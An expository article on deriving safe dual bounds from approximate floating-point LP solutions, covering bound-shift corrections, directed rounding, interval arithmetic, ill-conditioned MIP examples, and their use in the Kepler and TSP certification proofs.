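# Safe dual bounds from approximate floating-point linear programming solutions

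## Why can a rounding error undo a proof made by linear programming?

Linear programming means finding the smallest or largest value of a linear function whose variables must satisfy linear constraints. George Dantzig gave it its modern form in 1947, when he was a mathematical adviser to the US Air Force and wanted to compute supply and training plans that staff had been drawing up by hand. Keil (2009), in *Rigorous Error Bounds for Finite Dimensional Linear Programming Problems*, traces that history and lists later uses, from oil refineries to image restoration. Dantzig's simplex method is still a good way to solve a linear program (LP).

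An LP solver returns a good plan and a set of multipliers that can be used to prove that no better plan exists. Most planners never need the proof. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) lists chip design verification, combinatorial auctions and computer proofs in mathematics as applications that require absolute certainty. But solvers compute with limited precision, so the multipliers come out slightly wrong, and a proof that uses them may be invalid. These applications need a safe dual bound, which is a lower bound on the optimum that holds despite the rounding errors made in computing it.

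### The bound that a linear program proves

An LP is the problem of finding the x that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b and l ≤ x ≤ u. The vector x holds the variables, and c holds their objective coefficients. Each row of A and the matching entry of b define one constraint, and l and u are the lower and upper bounds on the variables. A point that meets all these conditions is feasible.

Suppose we want to minimise 2x₁ + 3x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 6, with both variables between 0 and 10. The point x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1 is feasible and has objective value 9. Adding 1.5 times the first constraint to 0.5 times the second gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 9, so no feasible point has a smaller value.

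Those two multipliers are a dual solution. In general a dual solution y has one multiplier per constraint, none of them negative, and the weighted constraints need not add up to the cost exactly. The coefficient left over on each variable, c − Aᵀy, is that variable's reduced cost. Write r⁺ for the positive reduced costs and r⁻ for the sizes of the negative ones, so that c = Aᵀy + r⁺ − r⁻. Then every feasible x satisfies

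c·x = y·(Ax) + r⁺·x − r⁻·x

≥ y·b + r⁺·l − r⁻·u.

The second line requires only the constraints, the bounds on x, and nonnegative y, r⁺ and r⁻. This result is called weak duality. Finding the y that maximizes the last line is itself an LP, called the dual program.

The derivation does not require the best y. In the small example, the multipliers 2 and 0 leave reduced costs of 0 and 1 and prove that the cost is at least 8, which is weaker than 9 but still true. So a solver that stops early can give a valid bound, as long as its dual solution is exactly feasible.

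The weighted constraints have to match the cost function exactly. Suppose the solver returns 1.5000005 instead of 1.5 and reports reduced costs of zero. The weighted constraints then add up to 2.0000005x₁ + 3.0000005x₂ ≥ 9.000002. This inequality is true, but its left-hand side is slightly different from the original cost function. Using the right-hand side as a lower bound on the original cost gives 9.000002, which is too high because the point that costs 9 is feasible.

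A computer can enforce the sign conditions by setting any negative multiplier to zero, but rounding also breaks the equation c = Aᵀy + r⁺ − r⁻. The dual residual is the amount by which an approximate dual solution violates this equation, and a correction that takes little computation can bound the resulting error.

### Branch and bound

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an LP in which some variables must take whole-number values, which makes it much harder to solve. The usual method, LP-based branch and bound, goes back to a 1960 paper by Ailsa Land and Alison Doig. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting LP, called the relaxation. If a variable that should be whole comes out as 2.4, the solver creates two subproblems, one with that variable at most 2 and the other with it at least 3. Together, the subproblems keep every whole-number solution and exclude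 the fractional one. The solver then repeats the process on each subproblem.

Splitting alone could go on almost forever. The method is usable because the solver can close most subproblems without dividing them further, making them leaves of the search tree. It can close a subproblem if solving the relaxation gives a whole-number solution, since nothing is left to search, or if the relaxation has no feasible point. It can also close one if the relaxation's lower bound is high enough. For example, if the best solution so far has an objective value of 10, and the bound proves that every solution in a subproblem has a value of at least 10, the solver can discard that subproblem.

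Multipliers prove infeasibility in the same way that they prove a bound. If all the costs are zero and the multipliers still prove a lower bound of 1, then there is no feasible point, because its cost would have to be both 0 and at least 1.

Hoen and Gleixner distinguish discarding a subproblem from the solver's other decisions. Rounding may influence which variable the solver splits on and which subproblem it takes next, but any choice leads to a correct search. The solver never returns to a discarded subproblem, however, so if the bound used to discard it was false, the best solution may be lost.

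An error in the sixth decimal place can make a solver discard a better solution than the one it has. When all solutions have whole-number objective values, a solver may round a lower bound up to the next whole number. The false bound of 9.000002 then becomes 10, and a solver that already has a solution of value 10 would discard the subproblem that contains the solution of value 9. Solvers guard against this by allowing some slack before they round up, but the size of the slack is a guess about the size of the error.

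### Floating-point numbers and tolerances

Nearly all solvers use floating-point arithmetic because it is fast and every number takes the same small amount of memory. A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation but in binary. The usual format, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The computer rounds any number that doesn't fit. One third, for example, has to be rounded in every binary format. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, it prints as 0.3333333432674408. ILOG, then the maker of the solver CPLEX, gave this example when warning customers against feeding single-precision data into a double-precision solver.

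Each basic operation also adds an error. The standards require the computer to return the exact result rounded to the nearest representable number, which keeps the relative error of one operation in double precision to at most 2⁻⁵³, roughly 10⁻¹⁶. An error this small is usually harmless in a single operation, but rounding breaks some ordinary laws of arithmetic. Keil gives the example of adding 2⁻⁵³ to 1 twice. Each addition rounds back to 1, so the total is 1. Adding the two small numbers to each other first gives a total greater than 1. A simplex run performs a very large number of such operations, each on the results of earlier ones.

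A solver therefore treats any violation below a set tolerance as zero, rather than testing whether two computed numbers are equal or whether a constraint holds to the last digit. Gleixner (2024) puts typical tolerances between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so 0.9999999 can pass for 1. The default feasibility tolerance in the academic solver SCIP is 10⁻⁶. The false multiplier above produced an error of 0.0000005 in each cost coefficient, which is half that tolerance.

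The effect of a tolerance also depends on how the problem is written. In Gleixner's example, a quantity x must be at least 1 and a switch y is either 0 or 1. The constraint x ≤ 10⁶y allows x to be positive only when the switch is on. At x = 1 and y = 0, this constraint is violated by 1, so any solver would reject the point. Dividing both sides by a million gives the equivalent constraint 10⁻⁶x ≤ y. The same point violates this version by only 10⁻⁶, so a solver with that tolerance accepts x = 1 with the switch off.

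Solvers use tolerances in the hope that a point with tiny violations lies close to a true solution. Gleixner notes that the solver has actually found an exact solution to a slightly perturbed problem. Whether that solution is useful depends on how much the answer changes when the data change. The condition number of a problem measures this sensitivity, and multiplying it by the size of the perturbation gives a bound on the error in the answer. An ill-conditioned problem has a huge condition number.

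### Rounding in a known direction

Exact LP solvers avoid the difficulty by computing in fractions, but Hoen and Gleixner observe that re-solving each leaf this way is too slow for all but small problems. A faster option is to allow rounding errors and track whether they put the result above or below the true value.

The floating-point standards make this possible by requiring a few other modes besides rounding to the nearest number. With directed rounding, the computer rounds each result always down or always up. To three decimal places, one third becomes 0.333 rounded down and 0.334 rounded up. In double precision, 1 + 2⁻⁵³ becomes 1 rounded down and 1 + 2⁻⁵² rounded up. Directed rounding can give a number that is certainly no larger than the true one, but any quantity being subtracted must be rounded up. For example, a lower bound on 1 − 1/3 must use 0.334 for the third, which gives 0.666.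 Using 0.333 would give 0.667, which is above the true value.

Interval arithmetic handles that bookkeeping by representing each quantity with a lower and an upper endpoint, rounded outward so that the true value always lies between them. One third becomes [0.333, 0.334]. Subtracting this interval from 1 gives [0.666, 0.667], and multiplying the original interval by 3 gives [0.999, 1.002], which contains the exact answer, 1. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the endpoints, so a program has to treat positive and negative factors differently. Interval arithmetic is usually traced to a book by Ramon Moore from the 1960s.

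The drawback of interval arithmetic is that intervals can become wider than necessary. Subtracting [0.333, 0.334] from itself gives [−0.001, 0.001], although the true difference is zero, because the method doesn't use the fact that both intervals stand for the same number. Over a long calculation, this widening can make the result useless, so it is better not to run a whole LP solver in intervals. Weak duality makes that unnecessary. Since any multipliers give a valid bound, the solver can find them by any method in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and only the final calculation of the bound needs intervals.

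### Twenty variables and one solution

Arnold Neumaier, a mathematician at the University of Vienna, first ran into the problem in 1986, when he wrote a branch-and-bound program to draw the solution curves of algebraic equations. Every now and then a pixel was missing from the pictures. Years later he and Oleg Shcherbina took up the same fault in commercial software. Their paper *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer programming* (2002) warns that solvers can return wrong solutions even when all the coefficients and the solution itself are small whole numbers. Neumaier, in *Complete search for constrained global optimization*, a set of lecture slides, gives the whole example. It has twenty variables, and the task is to minimise −x₂₀, that is, to make x₂₀ as large as possible, subject to

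7x₁ − x₂ ≥ 5,

−6xᵢ₋₁ + 7xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ ≥ 7 for even i from 2 to 18, and ≥ −7 for odd i from 3 to 19,

−6x₁₈ − 17x₁₉ + 3x₂₀ ≥ −23.

All variables must be whole numbers. The first thirteen lie between 0 and 10, and the other seven between 0 and 1,000,000.

CPLEX 8.0 stopped after 16 simplex iterations, before splitting the problem even once, and reported that the problem was "integer infeasible" and the best bound infinite. Switching its preprocessing on or off made no difference. When Neumaier added the constraint x₂₀ ≤ 10, CPLEX found the solution 1, 2, 1, 2, and so on up to x₂₀ = 2. An extra constraint can only remove solutions, so the first answer had to be wrong. It is also easy to check by hand that this point satisfies all twenty original constraints with equality. The true minimum is therefore at most −2, but CPLEX had reported an infinite lower bound.

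In June 2002 Neumaier tried six more solvers through NEOS, a public server that runs optimisation software for remote users, and only FortMP solved the problem correctly. GLPK, XPRESS-MP and MINLP reported that the problem was infeasible, and BONSAIG and XPRESS found no solution.

The cause is that a small change in x₁ can produce a large change in x₂₀. If x₁ rises from 1 by a tiny amount δ and the first nineteen constraints stay at equality, x₂ must rise by 7δ and x₃ by 43δ, and each later variable moves about six times as far as the one before it. The shift in x₂₀ is roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ times δ, so a change in the last binary digit of x₁ moves x₂₀ by about 0.16. The final constraint does not prevent this shift because its three large terms nearly cancel, and its left side rises by only 4δ, in the permitted direction.

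So the relaxation contains a point with x₂₀ = 1,000,000 and x₁ = 1.0000000014. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, that value of x₁ counts as 1. In exact arithmetic, the constraints keep x₁ between 1 and a few billionths above 1, and once x₁ equals 1 they fix all the other variables, so the program has exactly one solution. In floating-point arithmetic, the difference between 1 and these slightly larger values nearly disappears. Neumaier describes the matrix of the twenty constraints as nonsingular but extremely ill-conditioned, with a numerical rank of 19, which means that the twenty constraints behave like nineteen in floating-point computation.

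The modelling-software company GAMS distributes the example as a test problem, and its *Rounding Problems in MIPs* recommends tight upper bounds on the whole-number variables as a remedy. That fits with what happened when Neumaier added x₂₀ ≤ 10, which limits the drift to eight units. The advice is sound for a modeller who already suspects trouble, but it doesn't help someone who sees only the message "infeasible" and has no reason to doubt it.

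These were the solvers of 2002, and newer versions may well handle this program. Also, in Hoen and Gleixner's tests of SCIP, the overwhelming majority of decisions were right. But this kind of sensitivity also occurs in standard test problems. Keil cites a study by Fernando Ordóñez and Robert Freund in which 71% of the LPs in the netlib collection were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data could leave the problem with no feasible point or no finite optimum. After preprocessing, 19% still were.

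A rounding error can make a neural network verifier certify a false property. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every permitted input, for instance that no small change to an image alters its label. It expresses the property as a margin, an output quantity that must stay positive, such as the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival. It then computes a lower bound on the margin over all permitted inputs, often with LPs, and certifies the property if the bound is above zero. If the true minimum is −0.000001 but the computed bound is 0.000001, the verifier certifies the property because the rounding error hid an input that violates it. *Delta-Complete Linear Programming Techniques for Satisfiability and Numerical Optimisation* (Sidaway, 2024) lists the verification of ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative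 ones with zero, among the newer uses of rigorous linear programming. Researchers have also constructed networks for which rounding errors make verifiers return wrong verdicts.

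## How is an approximate dual solution turned into a proven bound?

The simplest way to deal with the dual residual is to keep the solver's multipliers y, discard its reduced costs, and recompute them from the problem data as r = c − Aᵀy. The dual equation then holds by definition. Some of the new reduced costs may have the wrong sign for an optimal solution, but if every variable has finite bounds, it is easy to compute how much they can weaken the bound and subtract that amount. Names for this correction include bound-shift, primal-bound-shift and safe bounding.

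### Deriving the bound

Bound-shift begins by setting every negative entry of y to zero, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. (If a constraint is an equation, its multiplier can have either sign and stays as it is.) Since y·(Ax) and (Aᵀy)·x are the same number, the definition of r gives

c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x

for every x. As in weak duality, y·(Ax) is at least b·y if x is feasible. That leaves r·x, which is a sum of products rⱼxⱼ, one per variable. Each xⱼ lies somewhere between lⱼ and uⱼ, and the product is smallest at one end of that range: at lⱼ if rⱼ is positive, and at uⱼ if rⱼ is negative. Replacing every product by its smallest value gives

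c·x ≥ b·y + Σⱼ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

The right-hand side is the safe dual bound, and it holds for any nonnegative y. With y = 0, for instance, it is the smallest objective value subject only to the variable bounds.

For example, take the problem of minimising x₁ + x₂ subject to 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 2, with both variables between 0 and 10. The optimum is 1, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. The multipliers 0.25 and 0.25 prove it, because the weighted constraints add up to exactly x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Now suppose that the solver returns 0.2501 and 0.25. (A real solver's error would usually be much smaller.) The uncorrected dual value b·y is then 1.0002, which is false as a lower bound. The reduced costs are

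r₁ = 1 − (3 × 0.2501 + 0.25) = −0.0003,

r₂ = 1 − (0.2501 + 3 × 0.25) = −0.0001.

Both are negative, so the worst case for each variable is its upper bound of 10. The safe bound is 1.0002 − 0.003 − 0.001 = 0.9962.

The same proof can be written as a sum of inequalities. The weighted constraints add up to 1.0003x₁ + 1.0001x₂ ≥ 1.0002. The left-hand side exceeds the objective, x₁ + x₂, by 0.0003x₁ + 0.0001x₂, which is at most 0.004 because neither variable exceeds 10. Subtracting 0.004 from the right-hand side therefore gives the valid bound x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.9962.

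### Evaluating it with rounding

Evaluating this formula in floating-point arithmetic causes new rounding errors, but any number below the exact value is also a valid lower bound, so the program can use directed rounding.

The program computes each entry of Aᵀy twice, once rounding every operation down and once rounding every operation up. It then subtracts both results from cⱼ, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, to get an interval guaranteed to contain rⱼ. It multiplies each end of this interval by each bound on xⱼ, rounding down, and takes the smallest of the four products as a lower bound on rⱼxⱼ. If xⱼ cannot be negative, only the lower end of the interval matters, and two products are enough. Finally, the program computes b·y and adds the lower bounds for all j to it, rounding down throughout.

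Arithmetic with only four significant decimal digits shows why this care is necessary. The first entry of Aᵀy is 1.0003, which rounds to 1.000 under rounding to nearest, so the computed reduced cost is zero and the correction disappears. Directed rounding instead gives the interval [1.000, 1.001], which puts r₁ between −0.001 and 0. The second entry, 1.0001, leads to the same interval for r₂. The dual value 1.0002 rounds down to 1.000, and each variable can lower the bound by up to 0.001 × 10, so the computed bound is 0.98. This is weaker than 0.9962 but still valid. In double precision, the extra loss is usually negligible and most of the correction comes from the solver's error, because rounding errors are far smaller than the violations that solvers tolerate.

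Steffy and Wolter point out in *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* that this removes the need for exact arithmetic. Directed rounding is enough if floating-point numbers can represent the problem data exactly, and interval arithmetic covers the other cases.

Nearly all the computation goes into Aᵀy, which takes one multiplication and one addition for each nonzero entry of A. Most constraint matrices consist largely of zeros, so this is a sparse matrix-vector product. Rounding in both directions roughly doubles the work. Everything else takes a few operations per variable and constraint. Keil (2006), in *Verified Linear Programming*, gives the work as O(n²), or at most proportional to the square of the problem size. Older rigorous methods enclosed the optimal solution itself by solving systems of interval equations, which takes work proportional to the cube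 of the problem size.

### Repairing the dual solution

Steffy and Wolter derive the correction in a different way, by repairing the solver's dual solution until it is exactly feasible. The bounds on a variable are constraints like any others, so they have multipliers too: r⁺ⱼ belongs to xⱼ ≥ lⱼ, and r⁻ⱼ belongs to xⱼ ≤ uⱼ. The solver reports values for both, and they leave a dual residual

ε = c − Aᵀy − r⁺ + r⁻.

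The repair adds εⱼ to r⁺ⱼ where εⱼ is positive, and |εⱼ| to r⁻ⱼ where εⱼ is negative. The multipliers only increase, so none becomes negative, and the dual equation now holds exactly. This changes the dual value by εⱼlⱼ for each positive εⱼ and by εⱼuⱼ for each negative one. Steffy and Wolter prove this for maximisation problems, and Hoen and Gleixner give the minimisation version.

The repair always works because raising r⁺ⱼ or r⁻ⱼ, the multipliers on the bounds of xⱼ, changes only one dual equation, the one for xⱼ. Changing the multiplier of an ordinary constraint would change the equation of every variable in that constraint, so fixing one equation could break another.

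Both versions give the same bound unless the repair leaves r⁺ⱼ and r⁻ⱼ both positive. Suppose the solver in the example had reported r⁺₁ = 0.0001 and r⁻₁ = 0. The true reduced cost is −0.0003, so the residual is −0.0004, and the repair raises r⁻₁ to 0.0004. The first variable then lowers the bound by 0.004 instead of 0.003. The extra 0.001 is the overlap of 0.0001 between the two multipliers, times the distance of 10 between the variable's bounds. Cancelling the overlap, or computing r from y alone, removes the extra 0.001.

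Steffy and Wolter trace the idea to Concorde, a program for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a given list of cities. Its linear programs have one variable for each pair of cities, equal to 1 if the tour goes directly from one to the other and 0 otherwise. Every variable therefore has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1, so the correction simplifies to adding up the sizes of the negative reduced costs and subtracting the total from b·y. Neumaier and Shcherbina described the procedure for general mixed-integer programs with finite variable bounds in a 2004 journal article, which also contains their twenty-variable example. In the same year, Christian Jansson published a theorem that also covers some problems with infinite bounds. Keil notes that Jansson's result coincides with theirs when all the bounds are finite.

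### How much the bound loses

There is an exact formula for the gap between the optimum and the safe bound. Let x* be an optimal point. Its objective value is c·x* = y·(Ax*) + r·x*, and subtracting the safe bound from it gives

c·x* − bound = y·(Ax* − b) + Σⱼ [rⱼx*ⱼ − min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ)].

The term y·(Ax* − b) cannot be negative, because x* satisfies the constraints and y is nonnegative. It is the total slack in the constraints at x*, weighted by y. It is zero when x* and y are exact optima of the primal and dual programs, and normally tiny when y is a good approximation.

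Each term of the sum is also nonnegative, because x*ⱼ lies between its bounds and the minimum is taken over all values in that range. The term equals rⱼ(x*ⱼ − lⱼ) if rⱼ is positive and |rⱼ|(uⱼ − x*ⱼ) if rⱼ is negative. In both cases it is the size of the reduced cost times the distance from x*ⱼ to the bound where the minimum is attained.

A variable whose optimal value is its lower bound therefore does not weaken the dual bound if its reduced cost is positive, however inaccurate that reduced cost is. Neither does a variable that branch and bound has fixed, so that lⱼ = uⱼ. The losses come mainly from variables that lie strictly between their bounds at the optimum. Their reduced costs should be zero, but the solver's error makes them slightly positive or negative. In the example, both variables are at 0.5, which is 9.5 below the upper bound, so the loss is 0.0003 × 9.5 + 0.0001 × 9.5 = 0.0038,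 the difference between 1 and 0.9962.

The multipliers (0.2501, 0.25) give very different safe bounds if the upper bounds on the variables change:

| Upper bound on both variables | Amount subtracted from 1.0002 | Safe bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.9962 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.6002 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | −398.9998 |

The optimum is 1 and the error in y is the same in every row. When the upper bounds are a million, the nearly perfect multipliers give a much worse bound than y = 0, which proves that the objective is at least 0. *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts* (Cook et al., 2009) stresses this limitation. In theory, any mixed-integer program can be given variable bounds without losing its optimum, but those bounds are exponentially large, and the method needs bounds of reasonable size. If the correction uses a variable bound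 that is infinite, the safe bound becomes minus infinity, so such variables need other corrections.

The direction of the error also matters. If the solver had returned 0.2499 instead of 0.2501, both reduced costs would have been positive, at 0.0003 and 0.0001. The formula would then have used the lower bounds, which are zero, and the safe bound would have been 0.9998 whatever the upper bounds were.

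Errors on different variables cannot cancel in the safe bound, because the correction takes the worst case for each variable separately. Suppose the solver returns 0.2501 and 0.2499. The uncorrected dual value is 1.0000, which happens to be exactly right, and the reduced costs are −0.0002 and 0.0002. At the optimal point, their contributions to r·x* add up to zero. But with the original bounds of 0 and 10 on each variable, the correction puts x₁ at 10 and x₂ at 0, which lowers the bound to 0.998.

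This makes the loss grow with the number of variables. If 100,000 variables each have a reduced cost that is wrong by 10⁻⁹, and each can range over 1,000 units, the correction may subtract up to 0.1. In practice many of those errors might offset one another, but the formula does not account for that. A user can still calculate an upper limit on the loss afterward. The optimum is no larger than the objective value of any feasible point, so the loss is at most the gap between that value and the safe bound.

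### Proving infeasibility

Bound-shift also makes infeasibility proofs safe. These use a positive lower bound for a program whose costs are all zero, so r is simply −Aᵀy, and the condition to check is

b·y + Σⱼ min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ) > 0.

A nonnegative vector y that meets this condition is called a Farkas vector. When a solver reports that a program is infeasible, it can usually supply an approximate Farkas vector. To check it, one sets its negative entries to zero, computes the left-hand side with downward rounding, and tests whether the result is positive.

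Hales, Solovyev and colleagues (2017), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give a small example. In their example x₁ lies between 5 and 10, x₂ lies between 0 and 10, and the constraints are x₁ − 1.42x₂ ≤ 3.15 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6. To make x₂ disappear from the weighted sum, the multiplier on the first constraint should be 1/1.42, which has no finite decimal expansion. They use 0.704, with a multiplier of 1 on the second constraint. The sum is

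1.704x₁ + 0.00032x₂ ≤ 8.2176.

The left-hand side still contains a small positive multiple of x₂, but x₂ cannot be negative, so the left-hand side is at least 1.704 × 5 = 8.52. This exceeds the right-hand side by 0.3024, which is a contradiction. Rounding the multiplier up to 0.705 would also have worked. The coefficient of x₂ would then be −0.0011, and since x₂ is at most 10, this term could lower the left-hand side by at most 0.011. The left-hand side would still exceed the right-hand side by about 0.293.

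The published version of the proof gives 0.2974 instead of 0.3024. It puts a multiplier of 1.705 on the lower bound of x₁ and 0.001 on the upper bound, although 1.704 on the lower bound alone would be enough. The difference of 0.005 is the overlap of 0.001 times the distance of 5 between the bounds.

This test cannot pass for a program that has a feasible point, whichever vector the solver supplies, so it could not have confirmed CPLEX's claim that Neumaier's twenty-variable program was infeasible. Doubli later built a simple branch-and-bound solver that discards a subproblem only when a rigorous bound justifies it. On Neumaier's program, the approximate LP solver wrongly reported a subproblem as infeasible after branching had fixed the first four variables at their correct values. The correction did not confirm this, so the search continued and found the correct solution in less than two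 seconds.

A program that fails the test may still be infeasible. If its constraints contradict each other only slightly, the correction may be larger than the contradiction. The solver then has to split the subproblem further or use exact arithmetic.

### The Kepler linear programs

The largest mathematical proof to rely on such checks is the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998 using extensive computer calculations. He then started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof, in which a program called a proof assistant checks every logical step.

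The proof reduces the possible counterexamples to a finite list, each of which would have to satisfy a set of mostly nonlinear inequalities. To show that this is impossible, the proof replaces the nonlinear quantities with new variables, which makes the inequalities linear. For instance, replacing x² with z turns x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 into x + z ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and z ≥ 4, which contradict each other. Dropping the requirement that z = x² can only add solutions, so if the linear system has none, neither does the original.

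Irrational coefficients need similar treatment. The example with 1.42 and 3.15 comes from the constraints x₁ − √2·x₂ ≤ π and x₁ + x₂ ≤ √35. Since x₂ is nonnegative, raising √2 to 1.42, π to 3.15 and √35 to 6 weakens the constraints. If the weakened system has no solution, the original has none.

For about half of the candidates, the linear system was too loose to be infeasible, so the procedure had to split it into cases. This left 43,078 linear programs. The free solver GLPK supplied approximate multipliers, and a separate program adjusted them until the coefficients of the variables in the weighted sum were exactly zero. That adjustment requires every variable to be nonnegative and bounded. The proof assistant HOL Light then only had to add the inequalities in integer arithmetic, after scaling by a power of ten. It checked all the programs in about 15 hours, or a little over a second each.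 *Efficient Formal Verification of Bounds of Linear Programs* (Solovyev and Hales, 2011) presented such a procedure, and Solovyev developed it further in his dissertation, *Formal Computations and Methods* (2013).

In an earlier Flyspeck paper, *Proving Bounds for Real Linear Programs in Isabelle/HOL*, Obua worked on the roughly 100,000 linear programs of Hales's original proof, using a different proof assistant.

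### What still has to be trusted

A safe bound is valid even if the LP solver's output is inaccurate, but it can be invalid if there is an error in the problem data, the variable bounds or the short computation that produces it.

The data may already contain rounding errors, because the computer rounds coefficients such as 0.1 when it stores them. A version of the correction handles this by requiring only a lower and an upper bound on each entry of A and c. Hales and McLaughlin's *A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, which uses several hundred linear programs, states this version as a lemma. The residual becomes an interval that accounts for both the uncertainty in the data and the solver's error, so the resulting bound holds for every matrix and cost vector in the given ranges. Obua proved the lemma formally.

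The variable bounds must hold for every point that the user cares about. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, warn that using bounds that are not part of the linear program can easily lead to errors. If a user assumes that a variable never exceeds 1,000 but it equals 2,000 at the true optimum, the supposedly safe dual bound may be false. Variable bounds that software derives from the constraints must also be protected against rounding errors. Hoen and Gleixner derive theirs in exact rational arithmetic.

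The computation is short, but Neumaier and Shcherbina, who invented it, made two sign errors in their published formulas for constraints with both a lower and an upper limit. Each such constraint has two multipliers, and the paper took their difference in the wrong order. Its pseudo-code for directed rounding also added c where it should have subtracted it. Guilbeau and colleagues found the errors only because their own optimisation package, GlobSol, kept producing contradictory results. They list more than thirty works that cite the paper, but no one had reported the errors.

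They tested the published pseudo-code on a small stock-portfolio problem with four variables and an optimum of about 14,666.67. It returned a lower bound of −30,333.34, which is valid but too low to be useful. When they reversed the sign of the objective, the optimum became −18,000 and the code returned −3,022.57, which is invalid because it is above the optimum. The corrected code gave valid bounds of 14,526.39 and −18,962.81. They recommend evaluating the bound directly in interval arithmetic, because that formula is simpler and gives tighter results.

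LP packages also differ in the sign conventions they use for multipliers, which can cause errors. With the formula for constraints of the form Ax ≥ b, if all the multipliers have the wrong sign, the program sets them to zero and returns a weak but valid bound. An error in the formula for r, however, can make the bound invalid.

Publishing the multipliers along with a small program that checks them can increase confidence in the computation. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) does this for a record travelling salesman problem that took Concorde more than 136 years of processor time to solve. The checker has 6,646 lines of code and no LP solver. It reads a stored dual solution for each leaf of the search tree and corrects it using the multipliers on the upper bounds of 1.

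The checker uses fixed-point numbers, with 32 binary digits before the point and 32 after it. Adding or subtracting such numbers is exact unless the result is too large to store, which the checker tests for, so it doesn't need directed rounding.

The correction has to account for every variable, and with 85,900 cities there are 3.7 billion possible connections. The checker first computes one number for each city, which gives a quick lower bound on the reduced cost of any connection. It computes the exact reduced cost only where this bound is inconclusive. The linear program before any branching gives a safe bound of about 142,381,678 on the length of a tour, while the best known tour has length 142,382,641. Any connection with a reduced cost above roughly 962 therefore cannot be part of a shorter tour. The checker removes these connections, which leaves 265,259. It then confirms that every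 leaf has a safe bound above 142,382,640, which proves that no shorter tour exists because all lengths are whole numbers.

The whole check took about 569 hours of processor time, but the bounds at the leaves took only 70 seconds. Going through the 3.7 billion connections took another 24 minutes. Nearly all the rest went into verifying the problem data, because Concorde had added thousands of constraints during its search, and the checker had to prove that every tour satisfies them.

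## What can be done when variables have no finite bounds?

In the travelling salesman check, every variable lies between 0 and 1. In other linear programs, some variables have no upper limit, such as the amount of crude oil a refinery buys, or no limit in either direction. For these programs, bound-shift can return minus infinity even if the solver's multipliers are almost perfect.

The earlier example minimised x₁ + x₂ subject to 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 2. If we drop the upper bounds and only require the variables to be nonnegative, the optimum is still 1. The multipliers 0.2501 and 0.25 again leave a reduced cost of −0.0003 on x₁, but x₁ can now be arbitrarily large, so the term −0.0003x₁ has no lower limit. Even one such variable leaves no finite lower bound on the objective, and this would be true even if its reduced cost were −10⁻¹⁵.

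A missing upper bound doesn't matter if the reduced cost is positive, so a variable with one finite bound only needs a reduced cost of the right sign. A free variable has no finite bounds, so it needs a reduced cost of exactly zero, which floating-point multipliers may not produce. For example, when minimising x subject to 3x ≥ 1, with x free, the only multiplier that works is 1/3, which the computer has to round.

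Missing bounds are common. Steffy and Wolter found them in 31 of their 59 mixed-integer test problems. Keil and Jansson (2006), in *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library*, found them in 84 of 87 linear programs.

Sometimes a user can derive the missing bounds. In the example, the point x₁ = x₂ = 1 has objective value 2, so neither variable can exceed 2 at an optimum. With upper bounds of 2, bound-shift gives 0.9994. But for many programs, it is hard to derive bounds that are both proven and reasonably small.

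### Jansson's method

Christian Jansson's method slightly lowers the cost of each variable that has only a lower bound, slightly raises the cost of each variable that has only an upper bound, and solves the altered program with an ordinary floating-point solver. The resulting multipliers approximately satisfy the altered program's dual constraints. With the original costs, they give small reduced costs that should have the right signs, because the cost changes are meant to offset the solver's error.

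In the example, lowering both costs from 1 to 0.999 changes the exact multipliers to 0.24975. Suppose the solver again returns a first multiplier 0.0001 too high, so the reported values are 0.24985 and 0.24975. The reduced costs against the original objective are then 0.0007 and 0.0009. Both are positive and both variables have a lower bound of zero, so there is nothing to subtract and the safe bound is 0.9992.

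This does not help with free variables, because an error in either direction is fatal for them. For these, Jansson uses intervals that are certain to contain suitable multipliers. His theorem, from *Rigorous lower and upper bounds in linear programming* (2004), starts from an interval for each multiplier, none of them containing negative numbers (except for equations, whose multipliers can have either sign). The reduced costs r = c − Aᵀy then become intervals too. The theorem has these conditions:

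- Some y in the intervals makes the reduced costs of all free variables exactly zero.
- If xⱼ has only a lower bound, the interval for rⱼ contains no negative numbers.
- If xⱼ has only an upper bound, the interval for rⱼ contains no positive numbers.

The optimum is then at least the smallest value, over all y in the intervals, of

b·y + Σⱼ (rⱼ⁺lⱼ − rⱼ⁻uⱼ),

where the sum leaves out the free variables, and a product of zero and an infinite bound counts as zero. The proof is the same as for bound-shift. For at least one y in the intervals, the free variables drop out of the sum. Nobody knows exactly which y that is, so the bound uses the worst one. In the program with 3x ≥ 1, the interval [0.333, 0.334] contains 1/3, and the safe bound is 0.333.

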